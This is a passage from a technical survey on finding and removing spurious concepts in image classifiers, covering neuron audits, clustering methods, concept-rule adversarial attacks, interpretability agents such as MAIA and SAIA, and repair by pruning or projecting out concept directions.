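Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.27 to "palm tree", 0.22 to the closest valid concept and 0.24 to the empty prompt (invented figures). Subtracting the empty-prompt similarity gives a spurious score of 0.03 and a valid score of −0.02. If the neuron is also highly relevant to "ox", the classifier probably uses palm trees to recognise oxen. If a relevant neuron has two negative scores, it matches nothing on either list, and someone should inspect its example images.

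### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They labelled its neurons with several dozen ox-related descriptions, such as "horns", "pulling carts" and "grasslands". Some neurons that were relevant to "ox" matched none of these descriptions better than an empty prompt. The pictures that activated these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three tend to appear with oxen in ImageNet, where many photographs of oxen show farmers ploughing.

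They then added these concepts to the spurious list, along with "cart", "mud" and others, and ran the full audit. Units for palm trees, Indian people and carts were among those relevant to "ox", next to units for curved horns and short, rough fur. A person had already found the palm-tree and Indian-person units before the audit, with help from the list, which reduced thousands of neurons to a few unexplained ones. The researchers could also look up which other classes used the same neurons. The Indian-person neuron was highly relevant to "rickshaw" and "butcher shop", and the watermark neuron to "Lakeland terrier" and "bulletproof vest".

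To check whether these units affect the answer, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures with the spurious concepts but no ox. They then measured how well the classifier's "ox" score separated these from real ox pictures. The AUC was above 0.98 when the generated pictures showed only one of the three concepts. It fell to 0.91 when they showed all three, as an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five of 1,000 answers for more than half of these pictures. Testing the concepts only one at a time could easily have made them seem harmless.

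A second network, VGG-16, gives some evidence that the audit measures something real. Its relevant units included ones for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. Both networks' "ox" scores rose on pictures of a person pulling a cart across a savanna. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as the audit would predict.

Dreyer and colleagues also audited the ResNet on 26 more ImageNet classes, and found that every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched no valid concept. Snow contributed to "shovel", children to "screwdriver", and a neuron for Black people to "steel drum". This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers wrote only about 15 valid concepts for each class, and a neuron may respond to a legitimate concept they left out. The lists also treat backgrounds inconsistently. Snow is treated as invalid for "shovel",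 but "running through snow" is on the valid list for "red fox". The examples are more convincing than the count, since a steel drum detector clearly shouldn't depend on the player's race.

### Blind spots of the judging model

An audit of this kind can't be better than the vision-language model that does the judging. If that model has itself learned to associate carts with oxen, it may rate a cart neuron as a good match for a valid ox concept. It also has to know the subject. For a melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They found units for red skin and blue band-aids that were strongly relevant to the non-melanoma class, and a unit for measuring scales that was slightly more relevant to melanoma. (They also tried to repair this classifier, which a later section describes.)

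The labels were tested with generated pictures. A neuron's label scores 1 if pictures of what it names activate the neuron more than pictures of any other candidate label, and 0 if they activate it least. In the last feature layer of the ResNet-50, labels chosen from the ImageNet class names averaged 0.75, compared with 0.06 for random labels. With a list of 1,344 objects, parts, colours and textures, the average was only 0.45. In the first block of layers it was 0.53, but random labels scored 0.51 there, so the chosen labels gave almost no information about those neurons. Replacing the judging model with another version of CLIP lowered the average over several networks and lists from 0.54 to 0.49.

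The search can also miss a concept because of the relevance cut-off. In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues ignored neurons whose relevance never reached 2.8% on the test pictures. This is reasonable for the ResNet, where a single neuron accounted for up to 61% of the relevance. In VGG-16 the maximum was 8%, and a concept spread over many neurons could fall below the cut-off in all of them.

VGG-16 also has many polysemantic neurons. The average of such a neuron's crop vectors may not be close to any text, so these neurons tend to end up among the unexplained ones. To find them, Dreyer and colleagues divide a neuron's strongest crops into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. A high score suggests that the neuron is polysemantic. The scores correlated fairly well (above 0.74) with those of people who looked at the same pictures.

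### Clustering predictions

The methods that don't use a list assume that a shortcut makes the network behave unusually. Suppose a melanoma classifier has three neurons with these (invented) relevance scores:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D (with a ruler) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The rows for A, B and C have cosine similarities of at least 0.94 with one another and at most 0.31 with D, so picture D stands out. Neuron 3's column stands out in the same way. A researcher can therefore search for unusual pictures or unusual neurons.

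Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does the former. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and used it to find that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. For every picture of one class, the researcher computes a heatmap of which pixels were relevant, measures how much each pair of heatmaps differs, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at the groups. The search is restricted to one class because otherwise the groups may correspond to the classes.

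Heatmaps reveal a shortcut only if it appears in roughly the same place each time. They can reveal a watermark in the corner, but not a ruler that may lie anywhere. Anders and colleagues therefore applied SpRAy to the relevance scores of neurons in a hidden layer, where position matters less (see the table above). They also ranked the classes, according to Pahde and colleagues, by how cleanly their groups separate, so that a person can begin with the most suspicious.

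Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, argue that ordinary predictions deserve as much attention as unusual ones. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), describes the relevance vectors **r** of a class as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

*p*(**r**) = Σ λᵢ *N*(**r**; **μ**ᵢ, **Σ**ᵢ).

Each cloud *N* has a centre **μ**ᵢ, a spread **Σ**ᵢ and a share λᵢ of the pictures. The centre is a *prototype*, a typical way of reaching the answer. For a new picture, a low *p*(**r**) signals an unusual prediction, and the difference **r** − **μ**ᵢ shows which neurons contributed more or less than usual. In one flamingo picture, the "water" neuron contributed more than usual and the "red" neuron less.

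For the ImageNet class "carton", the prototype revealed an unintended concept that a search for outliers would have missed. Its most characteristic neuron responded to a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture, and predictions involving the watermark were not unusual for the class. The outliers were pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where cat neurons raised the "carton" score. Prototypes also exposed mislabelled data, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car".

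Relevance scores work better than activations for this purpose. Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the PCX clouds for one animal class could reject pictures of closely related classes, and got an AUC of 0.71 to 0.83 with LRP scores and 0.54 to 0.61 with activations. The main weakness of PCX is that someone has to choose the number of prototypes. If there are too few, a small shortcut gets merged into a larger cloud, as the cats did until the researchers allowed more prototypes. Adding prototypes makes them vary more from one sample of the data to another, and makes the spreads hard to estimate when a class has few pictures.

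### Clustering neurons

Searching for unusual neurons can work even without the network's training data. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) start from random noise and adjust it step by step until it activates a given neuron as strongly as possible. They make several such pictures for each neuron *i*, show them to the network, and record the average activation of every neuron in the layer. This gives a vector **r**ᵢ for each neuron. The distance between neurons *i* and *j* is

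*d*(*i*, *j*) = √[(1 − cos(**r**ᵢ, **r**ⱼ)) / 2],

which is 0 if the two sets of pictures have proportionally the same effect on the layer. A standard algorithm, the local outlier factor, then flags neurons that are much more isolated than their neighbours are.

Synthetic pictures can show concepts missing from the available data. One neuron in a CLIP model responds to Star Wars, which doesn't appear in ImageNet, so the ImageNet pictures that activate it most give a misleading idea of its function.

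Bykov and colleagues flagged about 1% of the neurons in the last feature layer of ResNet-18. The synthetic pictures for one of them, neuron 154, looked like Chinese characters. Its activation separated pairs of pictures that differed only in a watermark of random characters, with an AUC of 0.94. Its nearest neighbours also responded to the watermarks, although the algorithm hadn't flagged them, so the neighbours of every suspicious neuron are worth inspecting. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 flagged neurons produced similar patterns.

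They also found a neuron for Latin text in DenseNet-121, but only after raising the share of flagged neurons from 1% to 3.5%. The neuron still detected text after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.84. Anyone who adapts a public network to medical images may therefore inherit its text detectors.

The results also depend on the outlier-detection algorithm. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes plus the ten handwritten digits, then tested how well five such algorithms picked out the digit outputs. With the distance defined above, the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 across the five algorithms.

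When data is available, researchers can instead compare neurons by their relevance, which means comparing columns in the table above. Pahde and colleagues plot the neurons in two dimensions, with those that contribute to the same predictions close together, and look for isolated groups. The same approach works for directions. Pahde and colleagues describe a large search of ImageNet classifiers by Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), who took the 128 directions along which the activations varied most, ranked them by the classifier's confidence on matching pictures, and had people decide which were spurious. The AUC test in the ox audit comes from that work.

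### Results on medical data

Pahde and colleagues compared these methods as part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding a shortcut, representing it in the network, unlearning it and testing the result. They used images of skin lesions, endoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some artefacts were already in the data, and they planted others in one class: a microscope's black circle in 20% of melanomas, a timestamp in 10% of diseased endoscopy pictures, extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart, and static in one ECG channel for 50% of patients with a thickened heart muscle. The table gives results for convolutional networks. SpRAy and the neuron clustering both used relevance scores from a hidden layer.

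| Data and artefact | SpRAy | Clustering neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: black circle (planted) | Outlier group | Outlier group | Has a prototype |
| Endoscopy: insertion tube | Group, but no outlier | Group, but no outlier | Has a prototype |
| Endoscopy: timestamp (planted) | Outlier group | Group | Has a prototype |
| X-ray: pacemaker | Outlier group | Outlier group | No clear prototype |
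| X-ray: brightness (planted) | Outlier group | Not found | Has a prototype |
| ECG: static (planted) | Group, but no outlier | Outlier group | Has a prototype |

On the skin data, SpRAy applied to pixel heatmaps found the black circle but not the rulers, which were scattered over the whole plot. When applied to a hidden layer, it found both, along with band-aids in the class of ordinary moles, and skin markers and light reflections in benign keratosis. DORA singled out neurons for rulers and white hairs, and clustering by relevance found rulers and a bluish tint. The classifier used exactly the same ruler neurons for melanoma and benign keratosis.

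SpRAy grouped the affected pictures together for all six artefacts in the table, but two of the groups weren't outliers, so a search that flags only outliers would have missed them. Clustering the neurons didn't reveal the brightness artefact, and PCX produced no clear prototype for the pacemaker. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers knew which artefacts they had planted, and someone who expects a faint timestamp will more easily recognise a group of pictures that have it. A test with people who didn't know what to look for would be more informative.

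### Why shortcuts escape

In the ECG result, the shortcut was too common to be an outlier. Half the pictures of the affected class contained the static, so the network reached its answer in two equally common ways. Picture D in the table of melanoma pictures above would also stop standing out if half the rows looked like it. PCX handled the ECG case well, with one prototype covering 50% of the test data, exactly the share with static. Neuron searches have the same problem when a shortcut affects a large part of a layer, and Bykov and colleagues warn that DORA may then miss it.

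The search for outlying neurons missed brightness for a different reason. No group of neurons stood apart, and when Pahde and colleagues looked at the neurons that PCX had linked to the bright X-rays, the neurons' example pictures didn't make the concept apparent. People easily recognise a ruler in a set of crops, but a slight change in exposure has no outline and may look like ordinary variation between scanners. SpRAy avoids this difficulty because it groups whole pictures, and a group of unusually bright X-rays is easier to spot. The same happened with a vision transformer, where brightness was visible in the groups of predictions but not among the outlying neurons.

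Another weakness of both SemanticLens and DORA is that they describe a neuron by the pictures that activate it most. A neuron might fire at full strength on band-aids and at a third of that on pink skin. The 30 pictures that activate it most may then all show band-aids, even if pink skin is so common that it affects many more diagnoses. In a real example from Bykov and colleagues, the picture that most activates ResNet-18's "Siberian husky" output belongs to the class "dogsled", because a team of dogs activates that output more than a single husky does.

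When they use real pictures, they reduce this problem by dividing the dataset into blocks and taking the picture with the strongest activation from each. Smaller blocks give less extreme pictures. They compared the resulting distances between class outputs with how closely related the class names are, and found the best agreement with blocks of only 50 pictures. A tester can apply the same idea to SemanticLens by drawing a second set of crops from pictures that activate the neuron moderately and checking whether the label still fits.

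### What still needs a person

Computers do the collecting, comparing and grouping, but people still write the lists of valid and spurious concepts, work out what the members of a group have in common, and decide whether the network should use it. The last decision often requires an expert.

Isolation alone is a poor guide to whether a neuron's concept is unintended. When Bykov and colleagues searched a CLIP model, they flagged six of 2,048 neurons. The most isolated one responded to white backgrounds, which is odd for a late layer, but the other five seemed to respond to rare, natural concepts. A network trained on varied data needs some neurons for uncommon things, and a neuron for a rare disease would look just as isolated as one for a watermark.

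The bluish tint in the melanoma classifier is harder to judge. Pahde and colleagues count it as an artefact, which it would be if it were a colour cast from the camera. But a blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma, and Dreyer and colleagues listed it as valid in their own skin audit. A dermatologist would have to check where the blue appears in the images. A tester could then add the tint only to the surrounding skin and see whether the melanoma score rises.

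## Searching for inputs on which a concept fails

A unit can match its concept on almost every picture in a test set and still fail on pictures outside the set. A tester can therefore search the inputs as well as the units. The tester looks for a *counterexample*, which is an input on which either the concept unit gives a wrong reading or the network produces a wrong output from a correct reading.

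### Attacking a rule

An adversarial attack searches for a change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that makes a network give a wrong answer. A successful attack shows that the answer is fragile but doesn't show why. An attack on a stop sign might suppress the network's representation of red, or it might leave colour and shape intact and disrupt the step that infers "stop sign" from them.

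To separate these cases, *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes attacking a *concept-based property*, a logical rule that links concepts to outputs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Attach concept outputs to the trained network. Each comes from a linear classifier fitted to one hidden layer and is a number between 0 and 1. The network's own weights stay frozen, and different concepts can use different layers.
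2. Write a rule, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Any logical statement about concepts and classes can be rewritten as a set of such implications, and breaking one of them breaks the whole statement.
3. Turn the rule into a differentiable truth value.
4. Search for the smallest change to the picture that makes the rule false. Existing attack methods can do this, with the truth value in place of the class score.

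The third step uses fuzzy logic, in which truth can take any value between 0 and 1. In one common version, "and" is multiplication and "not *a*" is 1 − *a*. The rule is false to the extent that the sign is red and octagonal and the network doesn't call it a stop sign, so

truth = 1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop).

Here are three sets of (invented) outputs:

| Picture | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
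|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Changed so that only "stop sign" fails | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Changed so that "red" fails too | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

Both changed pictures would count as successes for an ordinary attack, but only the first counts for the rule attack, because we wouldn't expect a network that no longer detects red to report a stop sign.

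The derivatives of the truth value guide the search towards such cases. For the original picture, the derivative is 0.72 for the stop-sign output and only −0.04 for red, so the search begins by lowering the stop-sign output. Once that output has fallen to 0.1, the derivative for red is about −0.77, so the search strongly favours changes that keep red high.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that a rule attack never has a larger set of successful class outputs than the corresponding ordinary attack. For example, an ordinary attack succeeds whenever the stop-sign output is low. A rule attack also requires the outputs for red and octagonal to be high, so only some of those outputs count as successes.

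The expected gain in speed comes from each concept output being linear. The activations that count as "red" all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a method that tracks whole regions of activations through the network (which can also prove that no counterexample exists) can discard everything on the other side. A smaller target alone doesn't make the search faster, since it can be harder to hit. The paper reports no experiments, so the gain in speed and the value of retraining on the counterexamples are still hypotheses. Tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet are planned.

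Rule attacks can also find failures that leave the network's label unchanged. A counterexample to "not octagonal implies not stop sign" is a picture that the network still labels a stop sign even though the network's "octagonal" output has dropped. Ordinary attacks search for changed labels, so they would miss it.

### Errors that share a concept

An optimised change to a picture shows a possible failure, but the changed picture may never occur in practice. A tester can instead collect the network's actual mistakes and look for what they have in common. Some methods use an outside model to explain the mistakes. Domino describes a group of errors with texts that match it in CLIP's shared space of pictures and texts, and Bias-to-Text takes keywords from captions of the misclassified pictures. These descriptions may fit the pictures well but be unrelated to the cause of the errors.

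Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid the outside model by using a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from its own concept predictions. They start with the validation pictures that the model misclassifies and pick out the concepts that most affect the answer. If the model gives a concept probability *c*, its score on that picture is

*T* = (1 − *c*) × *D*(*y*₀, *y*) + *c* × *D*(*y*₁, *y*),

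where *y* is the model's original set of class probabilities, *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the class probabilities after overwriting the concept with 0 or 1, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They average the scores within each true class and keep the top concepts.

Next, they cluster the misclassified pictures by their values for these concepts, with extra terms that favor groups whose members share the same true concept labels and model predictions. Finally, they overwrite each concept again and measure how much a picture's group membership changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords.

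The method can miss a concept that the model consistently gets wrong with full confidence. If the model is certain that a concept is present, *c* is already 1, so overwriting it with 1 changes nothing and the score *T* is 0, even if the model is wrong.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known groups of errors. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the known groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For each known group, they took the best-matching discovered group and measured the share of its pictures that belonged to the known group, both among its ten most typical pictures and among all of them. The table gives both shares for bottleneck models whose two parts they trained together.

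| Dataset | Domino: top ten | Domino: whole group | CB-SLICE: top ten | CB-SLICE: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Training the two parts one after the other narrowed the gap in top-ten scores on Waterbirds to 0.78 against 0.72. In that setup, GEORGE, a method that finds groups without explaining them, did about as well as CB-SLICE on MetaShift.

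The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the concept lists included the attributes that define the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. In practice, a concept list may lack the attribute that causes the errors.

The explanations are more useful than the scores indicate, because the keywords also show whether the model predicted each concept correctly. In one Waterbirds group, the model misclassified landbirds on a lake as waterbirds. It had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for this group, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background was probably not the only cause, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. Repairing only the background concept would therefore probably have left many of these errors in place.

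In other groups, the model predicted all the keywords correctly and still gave the wrong answer, so the fault is in the step from concepts to answer. This tends to happen with combinations that are rare in training. For example, only about 1.5% of the men in CelebA have blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of the women.

For one group of misclassified women in the same dataset, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". Such examples support the case against outside models, but Konforti and colleagues could judge newly discovered groups only by inspection. Using the method on an ordinary classifier also requires first training a bottleneck model, whose errors may differ from the classifier's.

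### Agents that run experiments

Rule attacks and error groups both start from concepts that someone has supplied, but an AI agent can propose its own. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the first such agent for neurons in vision models. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that can also read pictures, to write short programs that call a set of tools. These tools find the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. If the top pictures suggest bow ties, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child and check whether the neuron responds to both. To limit confirmation bias, it can ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, to describe the results.

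Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons with known functions. In 73% of comparisons, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, which uses only the images that most activate a neuron. Human experts described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53% of comparisons, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, so MAIA was roughly as good as the experts and possibly a little worse.

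MAIA could also distinguish neurons that tracked a concept from those that relied on spurious cues. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own background, and asked MAIA which of 50 neurons tracked the breed regardless of background. It chose 22. A new final layer that used only those neurons was 84% accurate on pictures with different pairings of breed and background, compared with 73% for the original classifier. A layer that used 22 neurons selected by a standard statistical method from the same data was 76% accurate.

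But MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few pictures or favoured its first idea. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with SAIA, an agent that studies what a whole classifier or detector relies on and tests its own conclusions. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "the model detects teddy bears in educational settings", a separate language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high and others that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't differ clearly, SAIA looks at the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy-bear case, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its explanation. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

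To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with a planted dependence, such as a bird detector that gives full scores only to birds on beaches. When the dependence was strong, a language model judge rated SAIA's descriptions above those of each of three alternative methods in about 60% of comparisons. One alternative was the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. SAIA also found that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and that a CLIP model relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

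SAIA did much worse on detectors that either of two attributes could trigger. It found both attributes in 80% of cases for five detectors that needed them together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only 20% for five that accepted either one. The MAIA-style agent never found both in either set. Li and colleagues suggest that the search stops too early, after finding one attribute. This is a serious weakness for finding representation flaws, because either of two concepts can activate a polysemantic unit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one remedy for features in language models. Its agent keeps several competing hypotheses, tests each on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, and flags the feature as polysemantic if different hypotheses do equally well. The agent in *From Input to Output*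 (2026) also revises hypotheses about how a feature affects the model's output.

A simple loop can also produce good labels. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a small language model propose a concept for a neuron, generated five pictures of it, and gave the model the neuron's average activation, repeating this for ten rounds. In one case, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and a final step suggested the broader "physical exercise". On ResNet-50, the neurons' activations separated generated pictures of the chosen labels from control pictures with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect.

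However, that test closely resembles what the loop optimises, and like the activation rate, it can't detect a label that is too narrow. The correlation between the labels and the neurons' activations on real pictures was only about 0.08. This was the highest correlation among the four methods compared on that network, but a method without such a loop had higher correlations on networks trained on scenes.

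It's also unclear how much the freedom to design experiments helps. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what individual components of language models do. On six tasks that researchers had already analysed, it agreed with the published explanations about as often as a system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. But agreement with published work is a poor measure, because the underlying model had apparently memorised the findings for at least one task and some published explanations were doubtful. For instance, researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of cases. Li and colleagues' planted dependencies avoid both problems, which makes their evidence for repeated testing more convincing, at least for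 vision models.

MAIA and SAIA ran on language models much weaker than today's, so agents built on newer models would probably make fewer reasoning errors. Cost still limits how many units an agent can examine. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) therefore suggest first selecting the few dozen concepts that a task needs and having an agent name only those. They still want a person to check the names, partly because a correctly named concept may be one that the network shouldn't use.

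### Is the network at fault?

A counterexample may expose a fault in the test instead of in the network. In a rule attack, the values for "red" and "octagonal" come from classifiers that the tester attached. If the "red" classifier is poor, the easiest way to break the rule may be to find a grey picture that this classifier still scores as red. Dankworth and Schwalbe think concept outputs are probably easier to attack than the logic because the outputs are noisy.

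Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that fitted concepts can be fragile. They made small changes to the example pictures that define a concept, without changing the network. TCAV scores then wrongly suggested that stripes no longer mattered for zebras and that corgis mattered for honeycombs. The effect varied with the class and layer, but they repeated the test with 70 sets of negative examples, so an unlucky choice of negatives can't explain it. Random noise in the example pictures also shifted the scores. A tester could therefore be misled without any attacker, perhaps because the concept examples come from a different camera than the network's usual inputs.

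The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. If a person still sees a stop sign and the network's stop-sign output is 0.1, the network has made a mistake whatever the attached classifiers show. They affect only the explanation of the mistake. A counterexample to the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" deserves much less trust, because the network's answer is still correct and the only evidence of a fault comes from the attached classifier.

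To check the explanation, the tester can fit new classifiers on different examples of the concept and apply them to the counterexample, such as an image that a person sees as a red, octagonal stop sign but the network rejects. The search didn't use these classifiers, so it can't have exploited their particular errors.

- If the new classifiers also find red and octagonal, the fault is probably in the step from concepts to answer.
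- If they agree that red is missing, the change has probably disrupted the network's encoding of red. Adding red back along its pattern should then restore the stop-sign output.
- If they disagree with one another, the concept direction is too unreliable to support either conclusion.

If the person sees no red in the picture and only the original classifier detects it, that classifier is wrong. If all the classifiers detect red in a grey picture, the problem is more likely in the network's encoding. The rule itself may also be wrong. For example, a rule that labels every red octagon a stop sign would mislabel a red octagonal clock.

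Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest a broader comparison of the pictures produced by attacking the output alone, the concepts alone and the rule. If the pictures from attacks on the output resemble those from attacks on the concepts, the concepts are the weak point. If they resemble those from attacks on the rule, the weak point is the logic.

When an agent appears to find a failure, the test picture is usually the first thing to check. MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to carry out an instruction, and if it leaves out a bow tie it was asked to add, a bow-tie neuron shouldn't respond. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for edited pictures. One model outlines the object that the edit should affect, and the test accepts the picture only if it has changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it.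 This catches edits that alter the wrong region, but a person or a separate recognition model still has to confirm that the new object is the one the agent asked for.

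## Removing a flawed concept without retraining

The quickest way to repair a network is to delete the unwanted concept from its activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. This suits a spurious concept that the network encodes well but shouldn't use, such as band-aids in a melanoma classifier. It can't supply a missing concept, because there is nothing to delete, and it can't narrow a concept that is too broad. For example, deleting a "wheel" unit that also fires on clock faces removes both wheels and clocks. Those flaws need a better direction in activation space or more training.

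Even a successful deletion may leave the network with little basis for its predictions. Pahde and colleagues warn that editing can remove an invalid strategy without encouraging a valid one. The husky classifier that relies on snow, for example, would then do no better than chance.

A concept can also be spurious for one class and valid for another. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Its hurdle direction is related to its stripe direction, so deleting the hurdle direction may make zebras harder to tell from horses.

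### Setting neurons to zero

Pruning is the simplest edit. The tester sets the flagged neurons' activations to zero on every input and runs the remaining layers as usual. Replacing each activation with its average on clean inputs is often safer, because a neuron that outputs 0.4 on ordinary pictures contributes to many later sums, and setting it to zero shifts all of them.

Pruning a polysemantic neuron also deletes its other concepts. When neurons are redundant, pruning can instead remove too little, because the concept survives in neurons that the tester didn't flag. Suppose four neurons each output 0.5 for a band-aid, and the next layers add these outputs and cap the total at 1. (A ReLU can do this by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − total).) If a search flags only two of the neurons, pruning them lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the capped value stays at 1 and the repair has no effect. The capped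 value falls only when the tester prunes a third neuron.

### Projecting a concept out

Projection removes a direction instead of individual neurons, so it can remove a concept spread across many neurons. The standard version for image classifiers is P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let **v** be the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and let **m** be the average activation vector of pictures without the concept.

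1. Run the network up to the chosen layer to get the activation vector **a**.
2. Measure how far **a** is from the clean average along the concept direction, **v**·(**a** − **m**).
3. Subtract that amount: **a**′ = **a** − [**v**·(**a** − **m**)]**v**.
4. Run the remaining layers on **a**′.

Every picture now has the same value along **v**. Pahde and colleagues found that a pattern is usually a better choice for **v** than a classifier's weights. To remove several concepts, the tester projects out all their directions together.

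Bareeva and colleagues point out that the method assumes all other concepts are at right angles to **v**. Suppose the spurious direction is (0.6, 0.8), a valid concept lies along (1, 0), and **m** is zero. A picture with only the valid concept has activations (1, 0), which extend 0.6 along the spurious direction. Projection subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The valid reading falls from 1 to 0.64, although the picture never contained the spurious concept. A later neuron that fires only when this reading is above 0.8 would no longer fire. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine similarity between the two directions.

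Projecting out a concept can severely reduce accuracy on inputs that don't contain it. Bareeva and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on two classes of cartoon bird so that a green box in the background made the network predict class 1. Projecting out the box direction raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12% to 100%, but cut accuracy on clean pictures from 99% to 40%. Clean pictures of class 1 birds also had high values along that direction, so the edit pushed them towards class 0.

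On ISIC2019, projecting out the directions for band-aids, skin markers and reflections reduced clean accuracy from 83% to 61% in ResNet18 and from 85% to 52% in EfficientNet-B0. The directions were fitted to pairs of images that differed only in the artefact, so badly matched examples probably don't explain the drop. The reflection direction also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

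### Projecting only when the concept is present

Bareeva and colleagues reduce this damage with a reactive version. The network first runs normally. A linear classifier then checks the activations for the spurious concept, and the method applies the projection only if the classifier detects it. The tester can also require the network to have predicted a class associated with the artefact. In the example above, a correct detector leaves the clean picture at (1, 0), so the valid reading stays at 1.

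With the detector, the ResNet18 bird classifier was about 97% accurate whether or not the green box was present. On ISIC2019, requiring both a detection and an associated class kept clean accuracy within one percentage point of the original in all three networks tested.

If the detector wrongly flags a clean picture, the picture is projected and its valid reading falls to 0.64. If it misses a band-aid, the spurious concept stays in place. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures contain a band-aid and the detector is right 95% of the time on both groups (invented figures). Then about 48 of the 950 clean pictures will be damaged, and two or three of the band-aid pictures will go unrepaired. Plain projection would damage all 950 clean pictures.

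Detectors may also do worse on new versions of an artefact. The detector for reflections in VGG16 was 93% accurate on held-out data. When Bareeva and colleagues pasted reflections onto every test picture, plain projection raised VGG16's accuracy from 20% to 57%, but projection with the detector raised it to only 28%. They attribute the shortfall to reflections the detector missed.

Even perfect detection wouldn't protect a picture that contains both concepts. Its activations are (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), and projection turns them into (0.64, −0.48), as before. These pictures, such as melanomas next to a band-aid, are often the ones the repair is meant to help.

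### Pulling entangled directions apart

Two concept directions may overlap because the concepts occurred together in the examples, or because the network really does store them in overlapping directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit all the directions together and penalise overlap. Their objective is

(error of the patterns) + α‖**CC**ᵀ − **I**‖²,

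where each row of **C** is a concept direction of length 1. The entries of **CC**ᵀ are then the cosine similarities between directions, and the penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles. If α is too large, the directions become perpendicular but no longer track their concepts. The researchers therefore monitor how well each direction still separates pictures with and without its concept.

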